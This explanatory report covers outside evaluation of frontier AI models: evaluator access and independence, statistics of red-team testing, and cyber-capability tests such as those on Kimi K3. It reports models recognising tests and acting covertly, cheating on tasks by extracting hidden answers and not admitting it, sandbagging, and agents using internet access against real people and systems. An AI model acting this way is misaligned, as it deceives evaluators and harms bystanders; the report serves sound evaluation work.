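Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are becoming less useful for showing that a model won't deceive people or escape their control. Apollo tests models for such behaviour. The paper's argument starts from evaluation awareness, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it looks.

Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but a model may not write its suspicions down. Anthropic used methods that read a model's internal states and found signs of unwritten test awareness in its model Mythos Preview far more often than written ones. Such awareness can affect behavior considerably. In a project that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI, removing the model o3's reasoning about being in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse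 experiment, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't edit a model's reasoning and so could not have run either experiment.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to at least the model's raw reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, fine-tuning, all relevant tools and the model's activations. If a developer can make its model treat a test as real, outside evaluators should be able to use the same method. More generally, they should get whatever access the internal team had, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that something else works as well.

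In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues had placed activations beyond the state of the art, but by May Apollo was calling them part of the minimum. Apollo has an obvious interest in better access for evaluators, and it goes beyond its evidence when it says that evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and always materially affects black-box results. Still, this seems a prudent working assumption for tests of deception. The principle of equal access has merit even without that assumption, because an outside evaluation can't check the developer's most important result if only the developer's staff can run the most informative test.

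### The security objection

Developers worry that each extra form of access could expose something valuable. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who studies the filters closely will learn how to get past them, and a thief could steal the evaluator's notes. Someone with access to a helpful-only model could also misuse it.

Hurel and colleagues worked through these dangers in three workshops in late 2025 with evaluators, developers and security specialists. They list seven:

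- theft of the model, either by copying the weights or by training an imitation on its answers
- reconstruction of the methods behind it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- theft of an evaluator's login details
- access that continues after the work has ended.

Google supported the project, so a developer partly funded the case for caution, although the paper aims to make outside access workable. It also states that some of the threats are hypothetical and that its real-world examples don't necessarily come from outside evaluations. The closest example is from February 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. That leak is a strong argument against handing over weights, but a much weaker one against white-box testing in which the weights stay on the developer's own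 machines.

Most proposals let the evaluator examine the model while the weights stay with the developer. The evaluator can use an interface that returns activations or accepts fine-tuning data, or can work at the developer's premises. Apollo Research suggests isolated environments for the most sensitive work, but concedes that researchers still have to settle the technical details. Secure enclaves are protected computing environments in which neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. They may eventually help, but Charnock and colleagues consider them too cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

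Ordinary precautions from other industries cover much of the rest. Developers can issue temporary accounts that expire automatically, give each evaluator only the access the task requires, and log who connected and what they did. Staging access also helps, since a minor update may need only black-box access, while a much more capable model justifies the expense of a secure room. Hurel and colleagues caution that even black-box access isn't automatically safe, because an adversary who steals an evaluator's account can use mass querying to train an imitation of the model. They conclude that developers should fit the protection to the test instead of restricting access for every test.

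The demand on staff time is harder to dismiss. Someone at the developer has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visits, often in the weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms to reduce negotiation and appointing a single liaison for each evaluation.

### Information, time and computing power

Evaluators who lack information about a model can underestimate or overestimate its abilities. An evaluator who hasn't seen the system prompt may mistake an instruction to avoid a topic for an inability to discuss it. One who doesn't know what was in the training data may credit the model with solving a problem when it has memorized the answer. The Code includes the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results among the information evaluators should receive as appropriate.

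An evaluator can use the developer's past results to spot where its own scores are suspiciously low, but if it starts from the developer's tests, it may overlook the same problems. It is therefore sensible for the evaluator to design its first round of tests independently and look at the developer's results afterwards.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, which is slightly softer than a fixed minimum. The period has to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses, but rarely have time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. Evaluators who are rushed mainly miss abilities the model has, but they can also raise false alarms, because checking a surprising success takes time.

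Extra time is of little use without enough computing power. If the computing budget runs out partway through a long task, the evaluator records a failure that doesn't measure the model's ability. A limit on the number of requests may also leave too few attempts for a reliable estimate. Under the Code, evaluators should have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They should also have engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, since better elicitation can change a score considerably.

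These resources can replace one another only up to a point. Output probabilities partly make up for a short test, because they give a precise estimate from fewer samples. But a large set of documents is almost no use to an evaluator who has three days to read it. Some flaws, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), are very hard for an outsider to find even with the full training data.

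### What evaluators have received

Public records up to January 2026 show access well short of these standards. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues estimate that Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of the period in the Code. They found no developer that had given an outsider more than 20 business days or disclosed training data beyond the broad facts in their first level.

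Developers sometimes gave evaluators assurances without supporting evidence. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, the company attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. METR could not check this, but such a statement has some value because a developer takes a risk by signing a false one.

Government institutes have had better access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, the filters' scores, details of the design and a list of known weaknesses. Developers have also at various times offered outsiders fine-tuning, control over sampling and output probabilities, so every main part of grey-box access has a precedent. However, Charnock and colleagues found that developers don't provide this access consistently.

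By the spring of 2026 the gap may have widened in one respect. Apollo Research describes how Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness inside Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and then saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo was still asking for outsiders to have the same tool. Apollo did get deeper access for its work on o3, but that was a joint research project, where a developer can more easily grant that access than in the last weeks before a release.

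### Confidentiality and the right to publish

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees the questions can train the model on them or adjust its filters to catch them, and the next test will measure preparation instead of safety. The Code therefore bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission.

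This rule can conflict with the security logs that developers want. A log that records every request in full would break the rule, but one that records only connections might miss misuse of the model by an evaluator or by someone who has stolen an evaluator's password. The contract should specify what the log contains, who may read it and when the developer deletes it.

Control over publication affects what readers can infer from a series of evaluations. If developers can block unwelcome reports, ten published reports without a serious finding may mean that all ten models are safe, or that developers withheld the reports of twenty other evaluations. Some delay in publication is reasonable, because a report on an unfixed weakness may help attackers.

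The Code is most specific about evaluators who study a model after its release. A signatory must give an adequate number of them free access, and must not retaliate against them for testing or publishing if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It can't delay publication by more than 30 business days (six weeks) unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk. During the delay, the public may be using a model with a flaw that only the developer and the evaluator know about.

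For tests before release, the developer must give the AI Office any available reports from its evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators keep control over publication, but the Code sets no deadline here, and a strict confidentiality clause could prevent them from publishing. An evaluator who wants to publish should make sure the contract includes a publication date and a list of the permitted reasons for redaction.

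### Who is independent

Under the Code, an independent evaluator does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. It isn't obvious how this applies to an evaluator that the developer pays. The fee probably creates dependence if it covers most of the evaluator's salaries, but hardly does if the developer is one client among many. Illinois has a clearer rule for its compliance auditors, whose fees can't depend on the result. Support can also come in kind, like the computing credits that OpenAI gave METR for its Hugging Face investigation.

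Developers may influence evaluators more through access than through payment. As long as outside testing is voluntary, a developer can decline to invite back an evaluator whose last report damaged it, without giving a reason. The evaluator knows this when writing its report. Working for several developers reduces the evaluator's dependence on any one of them, and Apollo Research says it has worked with all the frontier companies on pre-release tests. But it also makes a security problem worse. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators with several clients may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

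An evaluator may be less independent if its staff move to and from developers. Former employees of a developer know where to look for problems, but they may share its assumptions or still hold stock in it. An evaluator's employee who hopes for a job at the developer has a reason to be lenient. The Code's definition mentions conflict-of-interest policies but doesn't say what they should contain, so the client has to ask about shareholdings, recent employers and any waiting period before staff can join a company they have tested.

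### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs people inside the developer who can explain what it is examining. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed how vulnerable those people can be to dismissal. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

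OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its policies, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports a public statement in which the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published details of what each person did.

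The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and never in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni, who had been working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor AI systems, believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

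In a joint letter of 8 October, they denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to the press concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or sharply narrowing outside auditors' access. They also urged OpenAI to keep its commitment to have outside safety monitors work inside the company.

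The two sides haven't published enough for outsiders to tell which account is right. The accounts are partly compatible, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. Any evaluation with a liaison faces this problem. If the rules are vague, a cautious employee will say too little, and the evaluator will mistake silence for the absence of a problem. A written list of what the liaison may disclose, with a named person to settle doubtful cases quickly, would protect both the employee and the developer's secrets.

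The Code offers such an employee little explicit protection. Its promise not to retaliate over testing covers only the outside evaluators. It also says that a company with a healthy risk culture doesn't punish people who publish information about systemic risks or take it to the authorities, but it doesn't mention people who take it to a private evaluator such as METR, which is not an authority.

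## Calculating how much testing a claim needs

The number of tests an evaluator needs to run depends on the claim, and mostly on how rare a failure the client needs to rule out. Four short calculations cover most cases. The figures in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

### When no failures turn up

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. Its failure rate might be zero, or low enough that 1,000 requests happened to produce no failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the largest rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

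The limit for 1,000 clean trials is 0.3%. If the released model receives 10 million requests of that kind a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 30,000 daily failures. The test can't rule out that many, although the actual number could be lower. An evaluator who wants to claim a rate below one in a million needs about 3 million clean trials.

One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. An evaluator who dismisses one failure as a fluke and reports 999 clean trials therefore understates the limit by more than a third.

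*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to public test sets. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used adversarial test set, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. The table shows how quickly a test of that size becomes less useful as failures become rarer.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 trials find nothing | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
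|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A run on AdvBench with no failures is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost none against a rate of one in 10,000. Comparing two models' failure rates takes more trials than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. By Kaur's calculation, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time.

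### When an attacker can keep trying

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt works with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries and a 95% chance within 3,000. A model that refuses 99.9% of the time will therefore stop most casual users, but not someone who uses a script to make thousands of attempts in an afternoon. Developers can reduce k by banning accounts. Banning the attacker's account after 20 tries lowers the chance of success to 2%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

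In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open-weight models 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak, to measure how repeating a question affects the chance of a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the questions produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74% had produced at least one. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

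The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But an average of 0.1% could mean that every wording works once in 1,000 tries, or that one wording in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating one request is almost always pointless, but rewording it 1,000 times will probably succeed. When the chances differ, the tester multiplies the attempts' probabilities of failing and subtracts the product from 1 to get the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

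Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of almost every question, and some changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one question about belittling people because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated risk went from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore use some of it to try different wordings as well as to repeat the same one.

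### What a clean result does to a prior belief

The rule of three gives a limit on a rate, but a client often wants to know how probable it is that the model has a particular flaw despite a clean test result. Bayes' rule calculates this from how likely the flaw seemed before the test (the prior probability) and how likely the test is to find the flaw if it is there (the detection power). Suppose the prior is 30% and the detection power is 60%. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the flaw, and the test finds it in 180 of them and misses it in 120. The other 700 also get a clean result, assuming the test raises no false alarms. So 120 of the 820 models with clean results have the flaw, or about 15%. With a detection power of 95%, the test would miss only 15, and the probability would be about 2%.

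A second test with the same power would lower the 15% figure to about 6% if its misses were independent of the first test's. If the second team uses the same methods, it will tend to miss the same flaws, and the figure will stay near 15%.

Readers will disagree about the prior because it is a matter of judgement. If an evaluator reports the test's power, each reader can do the calculation with their own prior. To measure the power, the evaluator needs a reference model known to have the ability or flaw in question, which Kaur calls a positive control. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability or flaw.

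A small control leaves a lot of uncertainty about a test's power. If testers plant ten flaws and find six, the estimated power is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. A clean result could then lower a 30% prior probability of a flaw to anywhere from 5% to 24%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the power estimate too high.

False alarms weaken a clean result too. Kaur gives a hypothetical red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would lower the odds by only a third. A high success rate against unsafe models therefore doesn't make a test informative unless the rate is much lower for acceptable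 models.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

If two teams test the same safeguards separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. Team B found 4 of team A's 12, or one third. If it also found one third of all the flaws, the total is about 30. The teams found 18 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain unfound. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number of flaws both found.

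Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts. That paper uses a version for small samples, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives a total of about 28 flaws, 10 of them not yet found. Both estimates are rough. With 3 flaws in common instead of 4, the simple formula would give 40, and with 6 it would give 20.

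The method assumes that team B is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not team A found it. Red teams often read the same papers and try the same attacks, so both find the easy flaws and miss the obscure ones. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. If the client instead gives one team biology and the other cybersecurity, they'll have few findings in common and the estimate will be too high. False findings also inflate the estimate, as does failing to notice that two differently worded reports describe the same flaw.

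For most red-teaming, shared blind spots seem the more likely problem, so the estimate should be read as a minimum. As *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains, the calculation depends on which flaws each team found alone and which both found. The client should therefore keep the two lists separate until someone has recorded this. Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to AI agents, for example to estimate how many actions are missing from incomplete logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets six conditions for this use.

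### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume independent trials, but people often write test prompts from a few templates, and prompts from the same template tend to pass or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how closely their results agree. For 1,000 prompts with ten per template and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The test is then equivalent to about 526 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to 0.57%. If prompts from the same template always pass or fail together, the test is equivalent to only 100 independent prompts and the limit is 3%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends also fitting a statistical model of the dependence.

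Several answers to one prompt aren't independent either. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer worse than a reference refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad, so readers can't work out the failure rate per answer, which is what matters to users.

Test inputs also have to resemble real use. Finding no failures on one kind of request puts no limit on the failure rate for another kind, unless the evaluator can argue that the model responds to both in the same way. Kaur found that prompts in two popular test sets were over three times as similar to one another as to real chat queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, and attackers' requests may be closer to the test sets.

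A measured rate also holds only while the system stays the same, and developers keep changing filters and system prompts after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one OpenAI model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but whatever the cause, a rate measured in March may be wrong by June.

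An adaptive attacker learns from each attempt, so p rises with k. Suppose p starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 tries. The attacker then has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries, compared with 39% if p stays constant. Adaptation also changes how to count a red team's clean result. An expert who sends 100 probes, each based on the last, has completed one trial in Kaur's terms. An independent repeat needs a new operator who hasn't seen the first one's notes. Ten clean campaigns leave an upper limit of about 26% on the chance that another such campaign would succeed (calculated exactly, because 3/n is too rough for so few trials).

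A model that recognises tests, as current models often do, may behave well in every trial and differently in use. More trials of the same kind can't fix this, because they would still measure only how the model behaves when tested. If such a model hides its flaw half the time, a test with 60% power has only 30%, and the clean result in the earlier example leaves a 23% chance that the model has the flaw, instead of 15%. A positive control won't reveal the problem if the reference model doesn't hide its own flaw.

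### Estimating rare failures from fewer trials

Running three million trials is practical when each trial is a short answer but not when each is a task that takes hours, so researchers are looking for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a sample of queries to predict the risk in a larger deployment. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the harmful behaviour, including queries that haven't yet done so. They take the ten riskiest, fit a line to how the risk grows with the number of queries, and extend it to the size of the deployment. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes they tried for this task, the figure was 72%, and 34% of forecasts were too low. An error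 of that size may be tolerable for an early warning, but not for showing that a model meets a fixed limit. Most of the misuse experiments also tracked the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to measure than the probability of all harmful answers. The method assumes that attackers don't adapt and that later queries resemble the sample.

Importance sampling makes a rare failure more common, then corrects the estimate of its rate. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is about 0.01%. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10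 to 20 times fewer samples. They tested only single questions to models that don't reason before answering, and the method needs access to the model's weights.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained the model to make the failure common, which let them estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where their results were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. On the smaller of their two models, 95% of repeated estimates for such events typically fell within a factor of about 16. The larger model had only about 2.6 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and the inputs were fixed.

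Another approach pauses the model partway through its answers and gives more of the remaining budget to the answers that seem likely to end in failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, used the model's internal activations to choose those answers. With 1,024 samples on three kinds of harmful request, their errors were 14% to 26%, against 31% to 129% for two rival methods. Those failures had rates between 0.25% and 4%, so they weren't especially rare. On a failure that occurs about once in 80,000 answers, the best versions of the method were only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

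These methods can fail without warning. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that some estimators return exactly zero for the rarest events because they never sample one, while another tends to overestimate. They suggest choosing by which error would do more harm, so an auditor worried about catastrophe may prefer the method that overestimates. The models they tested had at most four layers. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, drew a billion responses from a small model to check how well various methods reproduce its rare misbehaviour. The low-compute methods gave unrepresentative examples, and the accurate ones needed so many samples that they saved little computation.

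Outside evaluators also face an access problem, because reading or altering activations requires white-box access, which developers of closed models have rarely given. Replaying real conversations requires much less access. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the failures. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, they had correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual or extremist material. In those categories, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. The size of the change was harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall as replay, and the worst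 replay forecast was 21 times too low.

The conversations are private, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its predictions were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average, so it gives outsiders an inexpensive way to test a chatbot. For failures in agents' work, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times larger. Like any sample, a replay can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

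## Measuring dangerous capabilities

A capability evaluation measures how far a model could get towards some serious harm, using tasks that are safe in themselves. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's cyber abilities that month, and CAISI (2026) posted results on 23 July. The test was quick and limited, but it involved most of the choices an evaluator has to make.

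### From a threat to a set of tasks

The evaluator starts with a threat scenario that specifies who might use the model, for what, and which part of the work the model would take over. The AI Security Institute holds that evaluators need detailed scenarios to turn test results into a risk assessment. The scenario also determines how testers should behave. If the attacker in the scenario is a novice, testers should send the model requests like those a novice would write.

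Testing the harm itself would usually be dangerous, so evaluators choose proxy tasks that need similar skills. Kimi K3 was tested on two. The first was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to carry out the rest of the attack. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The second was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for reaching milestones, the highest of which is being able to run any code on the target.

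These two proxies leave out a lot. AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence that the model would do poorly in others. CAISI ran only some of its usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. The overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so CAISI gave it a wide margin of error.

### Running the model

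The evaluator next chooses a harness and a budget. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates its best-known measure, a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR first runs the model on a small development set to pick a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability, then tests it on a larger, separate set. Tuning the harness on the scored tasks would overstate the model's ability.

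METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. The runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to review suspicious transcripts, so the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Some outside evaluators have had less time than that with a model before its release.

Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Kimi K3 had ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and in earlier tests the best had completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the highest milestone, while the strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

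The setup also includes tools, which can make the test itself dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in one cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs live and reassessed the tests' design. Testing an agent without internet access is safer, but the agent may then be weaker than the attacker in the scenario.

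Scoring is simple when the model has to find a hidden string of text on a computer, because a program can check for the string. Open-ended answers need a marking scheme written by experts. AISI has another model apply the scheme and checks its marks against those of human experts.

AISI designed its testing in tiers to save time. Quick automated tests come first, and surprising results lead to expert red-teaming or studies with human participants. If the automated tests miss a dangerous capability, the more thorough tests may never be run. AISI listed this as an open scientific question in 2024.

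The last step is to compare the result with a threshold. AISI aims to decide in advance which results would put a model above each threshold, so that nobody can change the criteria after seeing the score. The Kimi K3 report instead compares the model with its rivals. This helps governments track how quickly open-weight models are catching up, but it doesn't establish how much ability is too much.

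### What successes and failures prove

Kimi K3's one completed run shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once it is inside. The nine incomplete runs affect estimates of its reliability, and so of what an attack would cost, but they don't weaken that conclusion. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators recommends considering the expected cost of each success, because an attacker may be able to afford many failures. At one success in ten attempts, Kimi K3 would need up to about a billion tokens per completed attack. That figure is rough because, with only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.3% to 45%.

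The 41 failures on ExploitBench support a much weaker conclusion. If the flaws were a random sample of their kind, the rule for clean results in the previous section would put the model's success rate below about 7%. But that limit applies only to the harness and budget that CAISI used. Repeating the test in the same setup would tighten the limit but wouldn't show what a better setup could achieve, so a failure doesn't change the lower bound.

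A perfect score also gives only a lower bound on a model's capability. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The test can't show how much harder a problem the model could solve. METR has the same problem with its own tasks and calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

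### How far elicitation moves a score

Some of these tests have greatly underestimated what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites the case of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw in CyberSecEval 2. When researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

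Newer models' performance still depends on their setup. OpenAI cites an AISI study of simulated networks in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model kept the relevant details.

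The consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models on breaking into a corporate network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the attack. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the firm then gave the model it had ranked 15th an attack harness, and that model matched Mythos. A government that restricted only the top few models on such a list would be assuming that attackers won't build better harnesses for the others.

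Evaluators sometimes have good reason to limit elicitation. In one set of cyber tests, AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness so that it can measure progress over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that testing this way understates what models can do. The capped results therefore can't justify deciding that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

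For that decision, the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, suited to the model's expected use and to the people likely to misuse it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared what eight developers had reported about models released in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as extra attempts, tools and custom harnesses, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned none. Those five may have used such methods privately, but readers can't tell from their scores how much effort went into elicitation.

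OpenAI's guidance, published in May 2026, would make such omissions easier to spot. OpenAI asks evaluators to report the exact system and harness, the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money, and whether performance was still improving when the budget ran out. If performance was still improving, they should describe the score as a lower bound. OpenAI also wants its models tested at least once in Codex, its agent software. This is a sensible minimum because customers use Codex, though a serious attacker may well build a better harness.

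### When the score itself is wrong

METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that relied on reward hacking.

The choice of how to count cheating made an even larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its time horizon in three ways:

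| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure seems the most defensible choice, but it can understate ability because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding those runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, so the main test contributed little to the decision it was meant to inform.

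Cheating is common across developers. AISI counts as cheating any shortcut that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each cheated in 37 to 67 of their 475 runs (7.8% to 14.1%). Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check, because AISI found that models often neither admitted it afterwards nor mentioned it in their written reasoning. METR uses programs to flag suspicious runs and has several people review them.

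An evaluator shouldn't simply discard runs in which a model breaks out of its test environment to steal the answer. The model has failed the task, but it may have shown a hacking skill that the task wasn't designed to measure.

Contamination also inflates scores. It occurs when tasks or answers appear in the model's training data, or when the model can look them up during the test. NIST, the American standards institute, found models looking up walkthroughs for cyber challenges online. Private or newly written tasks reduce the problem. OpenAI also suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before starting to solve it.

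Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. A model that declines half the tasks may score below 50% even if it could have done them all perfectly, so CAISI disabled the American models' safeguards before comparing them with Kimi K3. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, can also lower a score and is harder to spot than a refusal.

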